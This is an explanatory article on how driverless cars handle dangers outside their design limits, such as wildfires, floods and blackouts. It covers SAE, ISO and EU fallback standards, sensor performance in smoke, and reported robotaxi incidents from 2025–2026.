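# Wildfires, floods and other dangers outside a driverless car's design, and whether it may drive on against a human order

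## What does a driverless car do when it cannot go on?

A driverless car uses computers and sensors to do all the driving. Companies already run such cars as taxis. When one of them meets something it cannot handle, it stops. Suppose a wildfire has closed a canyon road, and a driverless taxi with two passengers comes round a bend towards the smoke. Its engineers wrote no rule for fire. The software detects a blocked road, or perhaps only a poor view ahead, and the car slows and stops in its lane. The car has not crashed, but it is not tracking the fire, and the passengers' safety now depends on where the fire spreads.

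### The system and its limits

Most of the vocabulary for this situation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), a document from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. That task covers steering, speed, watching the road and responding to what is on it. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, which engineers call the strategic part of driving. In a fire, giving up on the trip and heading for the valley means choosing a new destination, and an ADS can perform its whole task perfectly without making that choice.

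Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers meant it to work. These can include road type, area, weather, light and speed. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. The limits of a domain are not always this sharp. A highway system that needs visible lane lines may keep driving over a short stretch where they have faded, using its map or the car in front, but not where they are missing for longer. The ADS itself determines when conditions have changed enough to put it outside its domain.

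Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must deal with trouble. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds of a request. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the ADS must deal with trouble alone, and nobody in the car has a duty to respond. The classification is the same whether the occupant is a child, a blind person or a skilled driver.

Fallback is what the ADS or a person does when the ADS fails or the car leaves its ODD. In an automated fallback, the ADS tries to bring the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC), which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces "the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that gets the car to that condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

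A wildfire beside the road fits badly into this scheme. It is an out-of-context hazard, meaning a danger to the people in the car that is not among the road events the car's software can detect and respond to. Smoke may take the car outside its ODD, or a barrier may block its path, but in both cases the ADS is responding to a side effect of the fire.

### A fallback, step by step

*Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard numbered ISO 23793-1, gives three examples of what can trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre: a failure in the ADS or another part of the vehicle, the risk that the car will leave its ODD, and, at Level 3, a person who does not take over on request. If the ADS can still drive and the car is still inside its ODD, the car may stop for a while and then move off again, and this does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The pause and the manoeuvre would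 look alike to the two people in the canyon. The standard does not cover how an ADS should detect a failure and decide to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has no agreed way of classifying the many possible causes.

The car must then choose where to stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an early industry paper, sorts the outcomes into two types. In "park vehicle", the ADS can still steer, brake, accelerate and see well enough to leave the traffic lane and park. In "stop-in-path", it can only make a controlled stop along its current path. The consortium prefers parking, but it accepts a stop in the lane when, for example, the main power has failed and the reserve battery will run out before the car can cross heavy traffic to the roadside.

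The car then drives to the chosen place, sometimes at reduced speed. SAE International allows an ADS to operate outside its ODD for a time while it performs the fallback. ISO adds that the manoeuvre should stop the car in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule, such as a ban on stopping in a lane, if that lowers the risk.

Once the car has stopped, it has to stay still, and the consortium recommends holding it in place without relying on electrical power. United Nations regulators have been drafting guidance on how the car should be left. One proposal, summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, is that the car should be at a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. In SAE International's example, a Level 4 car that has a failure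 in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance.

Once it has stopped, the car waits. Under ISO's standard, an automated driving system that has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre cannot return to normal driving automatically. If a flooded or blocked road leaves no way forward, the consortium advises stopping in the path until somebody clears the obstruction or the fleet operator deals with it. SAE International describes much the same behaviour even for Level 5, which has no limits on its operational design domain. In a white-out or on a flooded road that no human driver could manage, the car might pull over until conditions change. Waiting is sensible when a fallen tree blocks the road, but in a flood it is sensible only if the water will not reach the stopped car.

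### From a straight stop to leaving the lane

ISO 23793-1 sorts minimal risk manoeuvres by how much driving they involve. The simplest is type 1, the straight stop, in which the car brakes under control but does not steer to follow the lane, so on a bend it may cross a lane line before it stops. In type 2, the in-lane stop, the ADS keeps steering and stops the car between the lines. ISO groups both as traffic-lane stops because they leave the car where other vehicles drive. The framework also includes the road-shoulder stop, in which the car leaves the lane entirely. This part of the standard sets detailed requirements and tests only for the two traffic-lane stops.

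An automated driving system (ADS) is supposed to pick the type of stop that best reduces risk, given the state of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and the framework allows it to change type on the way. Driving further before stopping is not always safer. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and slow gently to a halt. A low-speed shuttle in a town with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might do best to stop at once, because it can no longer detect what is ahead.

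A minimal risk manoeuvre can include a longer drive. SAE International mentions automatically returning the car to its depot, and the proposed UN guidance includes leaving the highway or going to the nearest parking spot. A car that turned round in the canyon, drove ten minutes away from the fire and parked could therefore satisfy the definition, but so could a car that stopped where it was in the smoke.

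### What a system can attain and what to expect of it

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued that this latitude is a flaw. Writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he proposed splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The attainable condition is the state the car can reach given every constraint on it, including the limits of its ADS. The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the limits of the ADS.

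Smith tests the distinction on three mishaps involving a Level 4 system. In one, the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic and the car cannot get to the shoulder. The best that any ADS could do is stop in the lane with the flashers on and call for help, so the attainable and expected conditions coincide. In another, a sudden blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle, and the two conditions coincide again.

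The case is different when a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do. But the shoulder is there and the car can still roll, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. Smith insists on counting a stop in the lane as a failure, though he says all engineering allows for some failures and this one may be acceptable.

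His reason is partly logical. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state an ADS can reach with its present abilities, every ADS always reaches it. A car that can only brake in its own lane, for example, would succeed whenever it did so. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in that the system reliably reaches the condition without human help, so on this reading any system that dependably stops would be Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer exist. Yet the standard example of Level 3 has long been a car that stops when its driver ignores a request to take over, but does not consistently reach the shoulder.

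Smith's remedy is a minimum standard. A car that cannot continue should stop outside the active lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the automated driving system (ADS), prevents it. This holds a poorly designed ADS to the same standard as a good one. He concedes that the ADS is hard to separate from the rest of the car, since a brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

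Regulators have moved some way towards such a minimum requirement. China's national standard of July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to the UN drafters, would have a car that leaves its ODD aim for a safe place to stop, whether or not a human is standing by. But according to a second SAE International comment, *ADS* (2026), the draft UN regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place or require anyone to report a car that has reached its final condition in one.

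On the canyon road, Smith's floor would move the taxi from the lane to the shoulder, which protects it from other traffic but not from the fire. Both of his conditions keep SAE International's purpose of reducing crash risk. His earlier idea of ranking stopping places comes closer to what the passengers need, since the list runs from an active lane up to the entrance of a hospital emergency department.

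### A crash, or some other loss

At least one standards body has changed the purpose stated in the definition. BSI used the word "crash" in the June and October 2020 versions of its vocabulary, replaced it with "a collision or other loss" in March 2022, and kept that wording in 2023. Burns, smoke inhalation and drowning would all seem to be losses, but BSI does not say so explicitly, and all its examples of why a trip might end concern faults, the edge of the ODD or an unresponsive driver. ISO's 2024 standard keeps "crash".

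The narrower wording assumes that less motion means less risk, provided that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly and is mostly concerned with ambulances and blocked streets. Drivers can at least steer round a parked taxi, but a fire or a flood does not adapt to one.

The name is changing too. FRAV (2020), the UN working group on requirements for automated vehicles, chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre is the best available response to the road conditions, not an absolute lowest point of risk. The new UN rules instead use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May amendment that replaced a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The newer term is a weaker claim about safety, and is probably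 more accurate for a car stopped in a live lane. The new rules are not yet law. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation to its member parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object.

### Three kinds of override

An override is a human order that replaces the system's own choice. The word covers three acts that have little in common during a fire.

Under SAE International's scheme, a user who wants a Level 4 car to stop can request a minimal risk condition, and the automated driving system then performs a fallback as it would after a fault. The 2019 consortium described an emergency stop for taxi passengers who notice a cabin fire, a violent fellow passenger or a threat outside. By contrast with SAE, it held that the resulting halt is neither a fallback nor a minimal risk condition. The passenger wants the car to stop immediately, and the consortium did not promise a good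 place to stop.

A move order tells a halted or hesitating car to go on, turn back or leave. SAE International's closest term is remote assistance, in which a distant worker gives the automated driving system (ADS) advice or permission while the ADS keeps driving. In one example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and the worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE International assigns choosing a new destination to dispatchers, not remote assistants, though the same person may do both jobs. An order to drive past the bag and an order to take the passengers back to town are both move orders, but they may have to come from different workers. SAE International's list of powers for a Level 4 passenger includes neither kind.

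In a takeover, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly, from the driver's seat or from a remote station. SAE International lets a Level 4 automated driving system delay a passenger's request to switch it off, and lets designers rule out a human fallback where that reduces crash risk. Some vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the cabin can take over, and the occupants can give only the stop and move orders that the makers built in.

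## Which dangers is a driverless car not built to recognise?

The software that steers a driverless car typically compares many possible paths over the next few seconds, scores each one and follows the best. Coming close to another vehicle makes the score much worse. Breaking a traffic rule also worsens it, as does braking or turning hard enough to make passengers uncomfortable. Tandon and colleagues similarly describe the usual planning software as looking for a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and they say its designers treat safety mainly as collision avoidance. Some newer systems learn to drive from recorded examples, but the recordings contain few rare events.

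On the canyon road, this score does not include the approaching fire. Waiting on the shoulder involves no collision, offence or discomfort, while turning round on a narrow road carries some risk of all three. The score therefore favours waiting, and would still do so if the flames were a hundred metres away.

A hazard is out of context because of how it reaches people. If a burning tree falls across the lane, it is an obstacle, and the software can brake for it. But heat from the same tree passes through the windows, and the score does not include it. Smoke, rising water or an attacker at the door can also injure the occupants of a car that has not hit anything.

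### What the European rules name

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for approving the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle. Annex II, point 1.2, lists objects and events that the system may have to detect and respond to:

- vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, wheelchair users and obstacles such as debris or lost cargo
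- road accidents
- traffic congestion
- road works
- road safety officers and police
- emergency vehicles
- traffic signs and road markings
- environmental conditions, with slowing down for rain or snow as the example

Point 3.1.4.1 lists the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD) that the ADS must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog and mist, road markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area.

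Neither list mentions smoke, fire, floodwater, railways, violence, earthquakes or sick passengers. The lists could cover a wildfire only indirectly, through fire engines on the road or smoke thick enough to be treated as fog. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left both lists unchanged.

Both lists are open-ended, and other parts of the regulation are broader. Point 1.1.2 requires the ADS to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". The definition of emergency operation covers events that need prompt action to limit harm to health or property, which would surely include a fire. But the detailed emergency requirements concern the risk of hitting a road user or an obstacle that suddenly appears. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the ODD, and one that never considered wildfire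 would not contradict either list.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. (A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults.) ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. This can be an insufficiency of specification, where the designers left something out of the description of what the car should do, or a performance insufficiency, where the description is adequate but a sensor or program falls short of it. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns either weakness into dangerous behaviour.

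The standard also sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to shrink Area 3 by testing cars on the road, running simulations and monitoring cars in service. Each scenario they discover moves into Area 2, where they can work on it. This process is far from finished. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that cars from Waymo, a robotaxi company operating in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they were not prepared to handle.

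These terms only partly fit wildfires and floods. Everybody knows that wildfires happen, so a wildfire is "unknown" only if it is missing from a company's catalogue of scenarios, as it may be. ISO's 2021 draft of the same standard also defined "hazard" narrowly, as a potential source of harm "caused by the hazardous behaviour of the system". By that definition the fire is not a hazard, although the car could create a hazard by parking in front of the fire.

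The final ISO standard is narrower still, because it excludes hazards related to fire, smoke and heat, among others, unless the intended functionality of the vehicle's electronics directly causes them. The drafters probably had burning components in mind. The standard covers how weather and other surroundings affect the car's behaviour, so it seems to include smoke that blinds a sensor. It is much harder to read the standard as covering smoke that suffocates passengers after the car has stopped exactly as designed.

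Wildfire risk is also hard to measure. As an example of how to set an acceptable risk, the draft derives an accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics. Those statistics contain little about people trapped by wildfires, and a test fleet could drive for years without encountering a fire.

### How the dangers differ

The dangers in the table below differ in how they injure people and how long people have to act. The times are approximate and start from the first sign that someone near the car could notice.

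| Danger | How it harms the occupants | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire and smoke | Burns, heat, poisonous gases | Minutes to hours |
| Flood | Drowning, after the car stalls or floats | Minutes, then seconds once it floats |
| Approaching train | Impact | Seconds |
| Hostile crowd or attacker | Assault | Seconds to minutes |
| Fire in the car's own battery | Burns, poisonous gases | Seconds to minutes |
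| Medical emergency | Late treatment | Minutes to hours |
| Earthquake | Falling structures, broken road | Seconds |
| Tsunami | Drowning, impact of debris | Minutes to hours |

Floodwater can look like road to a car's sensors. A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, but still water reflects many of those pulses away from the car, leaving a gap or a mirror image in the data. A camera records a smooth surface, and neither instrument measures the water's depth. Even when a car detects the water, it may not respond safely. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers a Waymo recall over a car that detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed.

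A train does harm by collision, so the software would score it as a collision risk if it detected the train early enough. A radar with a range of 200 metres, pointed along the track, would give about seven seconds' warning of a train travelling at 100 km/h. Prediction software may also wrongly treat the train as a large road vehicle that can brake or swerve. If the car is stopped on the rails in a queue, the software may be responding mainly to the vehicle in front.

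A driverless car treats attackers as ordinary pedestrians. It slows for them and stops if they stand in its path, so two people can hold it in place without touching it. Its tracking software estimates where they are and where they will walk, but not usually whether they mean harm. If the attacker is another passenger, the car's outward-facing sensors do not detect the attack.

A fire in the car's battery is easier to detect early, because the battery's electronics monitor temperature and voltage. The ADS will probably treat the readings as a vehicle failure and stop. Stopping is the right response if everyone can get out quickly, but a passenger who mistakes the stop for an ordinary delay may stay seated.

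In a medical emergency, the car may drive normally past a hospital because it doesn't recognise that its passenger needs help. A cabin camera might show the passenger slumped in the seat, but a sleeping passenger looks much the same. People also confuse the two. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on the way home from a party and found Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK.

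During an earthquake the car's motion sensors register shaking, which the software could mistake for a rough surface or a mechanical fault. Afterwards its map may still show a bridge that has lost its supports. The sensors cannot detect a tsunami until the wave is close, or a wildfire while it is still behind a ridge. Until then, a car on a beach road or near the ridge has a dry surface, a clear view and no reason to move. Authorities may already have issued a warning, but it will not affect the car unless somebody has connected such warnings to the fleet's software or a worker acts on them.

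### What smoke does to the sensors

Smoke usually appears to the software as a disturbance in the sensor data. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (2023) distinguishes four effects on lidar. Thin smoke lets the pulses through, thicker smoke blocks part or all of the view, and in the worst case the lidar returns no data.

Smoke can look solid to a driverless car before it blocks the car's view. According to *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021), a car may mistake dense smoke, fog or dust for an obstacle and brake hard. In the road tests in *All Weather Perception* (2016), the software grouped reflections from a plume behind another vehicle into two objects, one the size of a person and the other the size of a car. A driverless taxi might therefore stop at the edge of smoke because it has mistaken the smoke for pedestrians.

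The most useful measurements come from a fire in an Austrian test tunnel. In *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel*, Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka (2023) burned a car tyre in a mixture of petrol and diesel and pointed four kinds of sensor at ten targets between 15 and 66 metres away. In the first of two tests, the lidar lost the farthest target and then, within three minutes, all the others. The ordinary camera's range was about five metres shorter than the lidar's. In the second test, where the smoke thickened faster, the lidar failed a little before the camera.

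The thermal camera, which records heat, kept almost all its targets in view, apart from short interruptions when flames or very hot smoke passed in front of it. Radar showed no visible loss up to its 40-metre limit. However, the team has no radar recordings from the densest smoke in the first test, because nobody could operate the instrument then, so the radar result is weaker than it looks.

Hot smoke rises, so the lidar could still measure the lower part of a target after the upper part had vanished. Ladstaedter and colleagues advise mounting the instrument as low as possible in a smoky tunnel. Many robotaxis carry their main lidar on the roof, where it has a good view in traffic but would be poorly placed under a layer of smoke. Outdoors, wind may mix the smoke down to the road and remove the advantage of a low position.

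Earlier work on fires inside buildings gives a similar ranking. Starr and Lattimer (2014) tested eleven instruments and found that lidar distances became inaccurate once visibility fell below four metres. A pair of infrared cameras measured distance to within 10% and radar to within 1%, however thick the smoke was. According to the survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), radar has the advantage because smoke particles are much smaller than its wavelength and so hardly affect the signal.

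A car in smoke can also lose track of its position. Many systems estimate their position by matching lidar measurements to a map or to the previous scan. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), researchers drove a small robot through dense artificial smoke outdoors, and a standard lidar positioning program failed immediately. Artificial smoke is cooler than real smoke and spreads differently, so Ladstaedter and colleagues refused to use it.

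There are more results from fog, but they apply less well to smoke because moist fog and hot, dry smoke affect an infrared laser differently. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) found that when visibility fell below 40 metres, four laser scanners could detect objects only at distances under 25 metres. Part of this loss comes from the processing. *Fog-FWL* (2026) shows that conventional software discards most of the reflections from objects in dense fog, so better software might recover some of them.

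Engineers are making good progress on seeing through smoke, but this does not measure the fire itself. The 2023 filtration method removes smoke from the lidar data as noise. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) describes a system that detects smoke when the camera image loses contrast, then relies more on radar. Both methods help a machine keep going, so a car equipped with them might drive more steadily towards the flames. According to *Understanding Fire Through* (2026), ordinary robot navigation uses geometric maps and obstacle avoidance, and does not explicitly account for fire. In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software might not even detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

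### When the car is already standing still

A moving car at least has its sensors on. When a car is stationary, how likely anyone is to notice the danger depends on why the car is there.

When a car is parked and switched off, the ADS is not running, and the lidar, radar and driving computer are normally off to save the battery. A few low-power circuits stay on, such as the key receiver, the alarm and often a mobile data link, and some cars keep a camera on to record vandals. None of these is meant to detect a fire. The European Commission's 2026 rules on automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a space, require the feature to switch itself off once the car has parked. The 2022 regulation also requires events to be recorded only while the ADS is active, so investigators might later find no driving record of the danger. Unless the maker has provided a way to wake the car, only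 a person can discover the threat.

A car that has halted in a minimal risk condition (MRC) with people inside usually stays powered on and its sensors still track traffic, unless a power failure caused the stop. If the design includes a remote operator, the European Commission requires a way for occupants to call that person, and cameras that show the cabin and the surroundings. The occupants and the operator could therefore both learn of a fire if the mobile network is still working.

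Getting the car to leave is harder. Under the same regulation, it may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. If smoke caused the stop, that means waiting for the smoke to clear. An operator may request a move to a better place nearby, but at no more than 6 km/h, a speed at which a kilometre takes ten minutes. There may also be people on the ground next to the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) records that Zoox recalled software that, at speeds below 0.5 metres a second, might miss a person lying right beside the vehicle.

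Waiting in a traffic jam is normal driving for an ADS, so it does not begin a fallback and may have no reason to alert a remote worker. The European list of events that the system must record does not include a long wait. If the jam is a stalled wildfire evacuation and drivers ahead have begun to abandon their cars and run, the software may register stationary vehicles and pedestrians on the road, both reasons to stay put. The passengers can probably tell what is happening, and so could a fleet worker who compares the car's position with a map of the fire.

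### A car in the garage

Suppose a parent comes home to a house at the edge of a forest, parks in the garage and shuts the door. The parent leaves a four-year-old asleep in the back seat and goes indoors to lie down. An hour later a wildfire reaches the next street.

The car is off, and its cameras would show only four walls if they were running. The car isn't connected to the smoke alarm in the hall. An evacuation message goes to the parent's phone, which is on silent. Some cars have a cabin sensor that detects a child left behind and warns the owner, but it is meant to prevent heatstroke, and the warning would not mention a fire. The child might wake and smell smoke, but child locks may stop them from opening the rear doors.

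Now suppose the parent wakes and uses the phone to order the car to drive itself out to the street. The ADS has to start up, run its self-checks and confirm that it is inside its ODD, which may not include a private garage or a smoky driveway. The garage door blocks the car until somebody opens it. If the car has a valet parking feature designed only for empty vehicles, the European rules allow that feature to operate only when no person or animal is inside, so the sleeping child would prevent the car from moving. That restriction is normally sensible because it stops a car from driving off with an unattended child.

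A car parked in the driveway is not behind a closed door and probably has a better phone signal, but it is still off. A sleeping adult has to wake up to get to safety, and smoke can make a person unconscious first.

In the garage, the parent's best course is to go to the car. If it has a steering wheel, the parent can open the garage door and drive the child away. If it has no steering wheel and the software does not start the car, the parent can still lift the child out, but they must then escape the fire on foot or find another car.

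## What happened when robotaxis met fires, floods and blackouts?

### A grass fire on Interstate 280

Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a car caught fire beside Interstate 280, a highway south of San Francisco, and the grass around it began to burn. The flames climbed a hillside to a college and jumped the highway. The California Highway Patrol closed the road in both directions near Redwood City. According to the Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, officers escorted stranded southbound drivers back to an exit, against the normal direction of traffic. One of the stranded vehicles was a Waymo robotaxi with one passenger in the back seat.

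The robotaxi did not follow the escort and kept heading south, then pulled onto the shoulder, apparently to get round the queue. It later had to reverse because the cars in front were turning back. Waymo's remote workers could not get it out, so one phoned the emergency services to say that the police had turned everyone else round but "our car is not able to turn around". The Verge Today's *In a pinch waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026) quotes the recording, which the technology news site TechCrunch obtained through a public records request. The worker wanted officers to drive the car away and find other transport for the passenger, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*.

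According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a highway patrol officer drove the car to a car park about half an hour after that call. Waymo's dispatchers had authorised him to take the wheel, and he drove the wrong way along the highway with the automated driving system (ADS) off. Waymo did not offer rides in that area at the time and did not say whether the passenger was an employee.

This is the closest real case to the taxi on the canyon road. Driving the wrong way on a highway is normally among the most dangerous things a car can do, so engineers have good reason to rule it out. The police escort was an exception, and the officers had in effect given a move order, but neither they nor the remote workers could get the ADS to carry it out. A takeover worked only because this robotaxi had a steering wheel and an officer was free to use it.

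TechCrunch found at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to take control of Waymo vehicles and move them out of traffic during emergencies. Blasting News adds that some of these happened at crime scenes. Waymo has its own roadside team for this work but declined to say how often outsiders do it instead.

On Interstate 280 the car could not obey a legitimate instruction, so it stayed where it was, which was dangerous. Other robotaxis have driven into danger when they should have stopped. Any remedy has to account for both failures, because software that stops more readily would handle floods better but fires worse.

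### Stopping in the wrong place

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the ADS first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

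Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for them. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots.

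Each request was reasonable on its own. A car that can't reliably interpret an intersection should probably request confirmation, and on a normal day a worker answers promptly. But the power cut led a large part of the fleet to need confirmation at the same time, and a big wildfire or an earthquake could do the same. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, out of caution, and was now adjusting them for a larger fleet.

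Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The Star's figure of nearly 1,600 frozen Waymos seems to count stops as cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and a person had to retrieve it after the rest, fewer than 64.

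A few of those stops mattered a great deal to the city. At 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before Waymo suspended rides, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive about a Waymo blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the exchange and reports that he kept sending locations for three hours.

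On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that her dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for emergency responders 31 times. One caller waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. She also said that her department had trouble with the cars "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of several quiet hours.

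The two sides also counted interventions differently. Waymo knew of two cars that responders had moved by hand. Carroll said police had helped to clear Waymos from at least four intersections, but according to Futurism that help included phoning the company or a tow truck, so both figures could be right. Her larger complaint was that emergency workers were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance when they had other work to do.

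Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote workers treat each car as independent. Waymo's fixes concern the dark signals. An alert now tells staff when requests about them suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The company told the commission that the event raised no safety issue that its rules needed to address.

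Seven months later, Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time without a blackout. More than 100,000 people came to the city's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre and agreeing to limit where people could hail its cars. But the centre heard of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the show began, The Star reports. Several ran out of battery power in the queue, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach them. The city's emergency department said it took two hours to clear the stalled cars.

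At one corner, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Human drivers behind them gradually realised that the whole line was stationary, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said its roadside team had worked quickly with the authorities. The dead batteries are more worrying, because a car that has used up its charge while waiting cannot move when later ordered to, whoever gives the order.

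Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their belts fastened if the car cannot proceed, though it says they may use their own judgement and leave. A support worker contacts them if the software detects that the trip has been interrupted. Staying in the car is good advice amid moving traffic but could be fatal if a fire is approaching, and the passenger would have to decide when to leave.

Tandon and colleagues collected eleven incidents from 2022 to 2026, including one with a food delivery robot. Seven involved stops in a bad place. In one of these, several cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over during severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. Tandon and colleagues attribute six of the seven at least partly to the planning software, so better sensors alone would not have prevented them. In two of the other four, a vehicle moved off during a police stop. In another,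 cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and in the last, a car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit.

Most of the cases are bad stops, as expected in a collection about stopping. None of the summaries mentions an injured occupant. The stops mainly caused problems for people outside the car, including bus passengers, other drivers and ambulance crews.

Even that harm is sometimes smaller than it first appears. In the most recent case on the list, a Waymo stopped in front of an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The ambulance service said that an officer moved the car quickly and that the delay had no significant effect on patients, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

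### Driving into danger

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It slowed but drove on. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). It was the second such case in the city that month, after another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April. Cameras in Austin also recorded Waymos driving onto a flooded street and stalling.

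The ordinary rule would have worked here, because stopping in the lane before the water would have saved the car, at least until the flood spread. The software detected the water but gave it too little weight. NHTSA describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for water on faster roads.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the accident, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, the company narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This did not change how a car responds to water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

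Keeping cars away from floods is sensible, and Waymo could do it within hours. But it depends on somebody predicting the flood, and it doesn't help a car that is already on the road when the water rises. It also reduces service in dangerous weather. That is a small loss for most people, but someone without a car who hoped to leave a flooding neighbourhood by robotaxi might not find one.

In Hollywood, a Waymo with at least one passenger drove past emergency flares into a street that firefighters had closed for an active fire. It stayed for about ten minutes before making a U-turn and leaving, according to The Western Journal's *Another Self-Driving Car Goes Rogue in California*, which relays a report from the TV station KABC. Flares are a signal to keep out, so the car also missed an instruction. Its slow exit suggests that leaving a fire scene can be harder for the software than entering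 one, though a single secondhand report is weak evidence.

Fireworks also posed a smaller fire danger on 4 July. Rose Peterson and her fiancé were in a Waymo waiting at an intersection when a man set a firework on the road and lit it. The car drove forward over the firework as it exploded. Peterson said the car smelled as if it was burning, but it kept going until it stalled at another intersection, where the couple got out and walked. That night a different Waymo, which was empty, drove over a firework and caught fire. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries.

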